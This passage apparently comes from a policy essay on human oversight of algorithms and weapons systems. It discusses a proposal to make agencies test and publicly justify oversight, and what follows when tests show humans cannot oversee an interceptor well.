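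Green accepts part of this, since he doesn't propose to leave algorithms unsupervised. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that its planned form of oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review the justification before the agency goes ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the institution instead of the human overseer.

That proposal is hard to apply to weapons, because an armed force will not publish tests that show how to fool its operators. An independent body with access to secret information could review them. Tests before deployment would also miss the decline in skill that Bainbridge predicted, so the reviewer would have to repeat them after overseers had spent a year or two with the system.

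Sometimes the tests will show that nobody can oversee the system well enough. Human oversight should then no longer count as a reason to approve it. A government might still decide to use an interceptor that destroys uncrewed drones, because the interceptor is reliable and the alternative is worse. The government would have to defend that choice on the interceptor's record and the limits set on its use, without claiming that the operator could step in.
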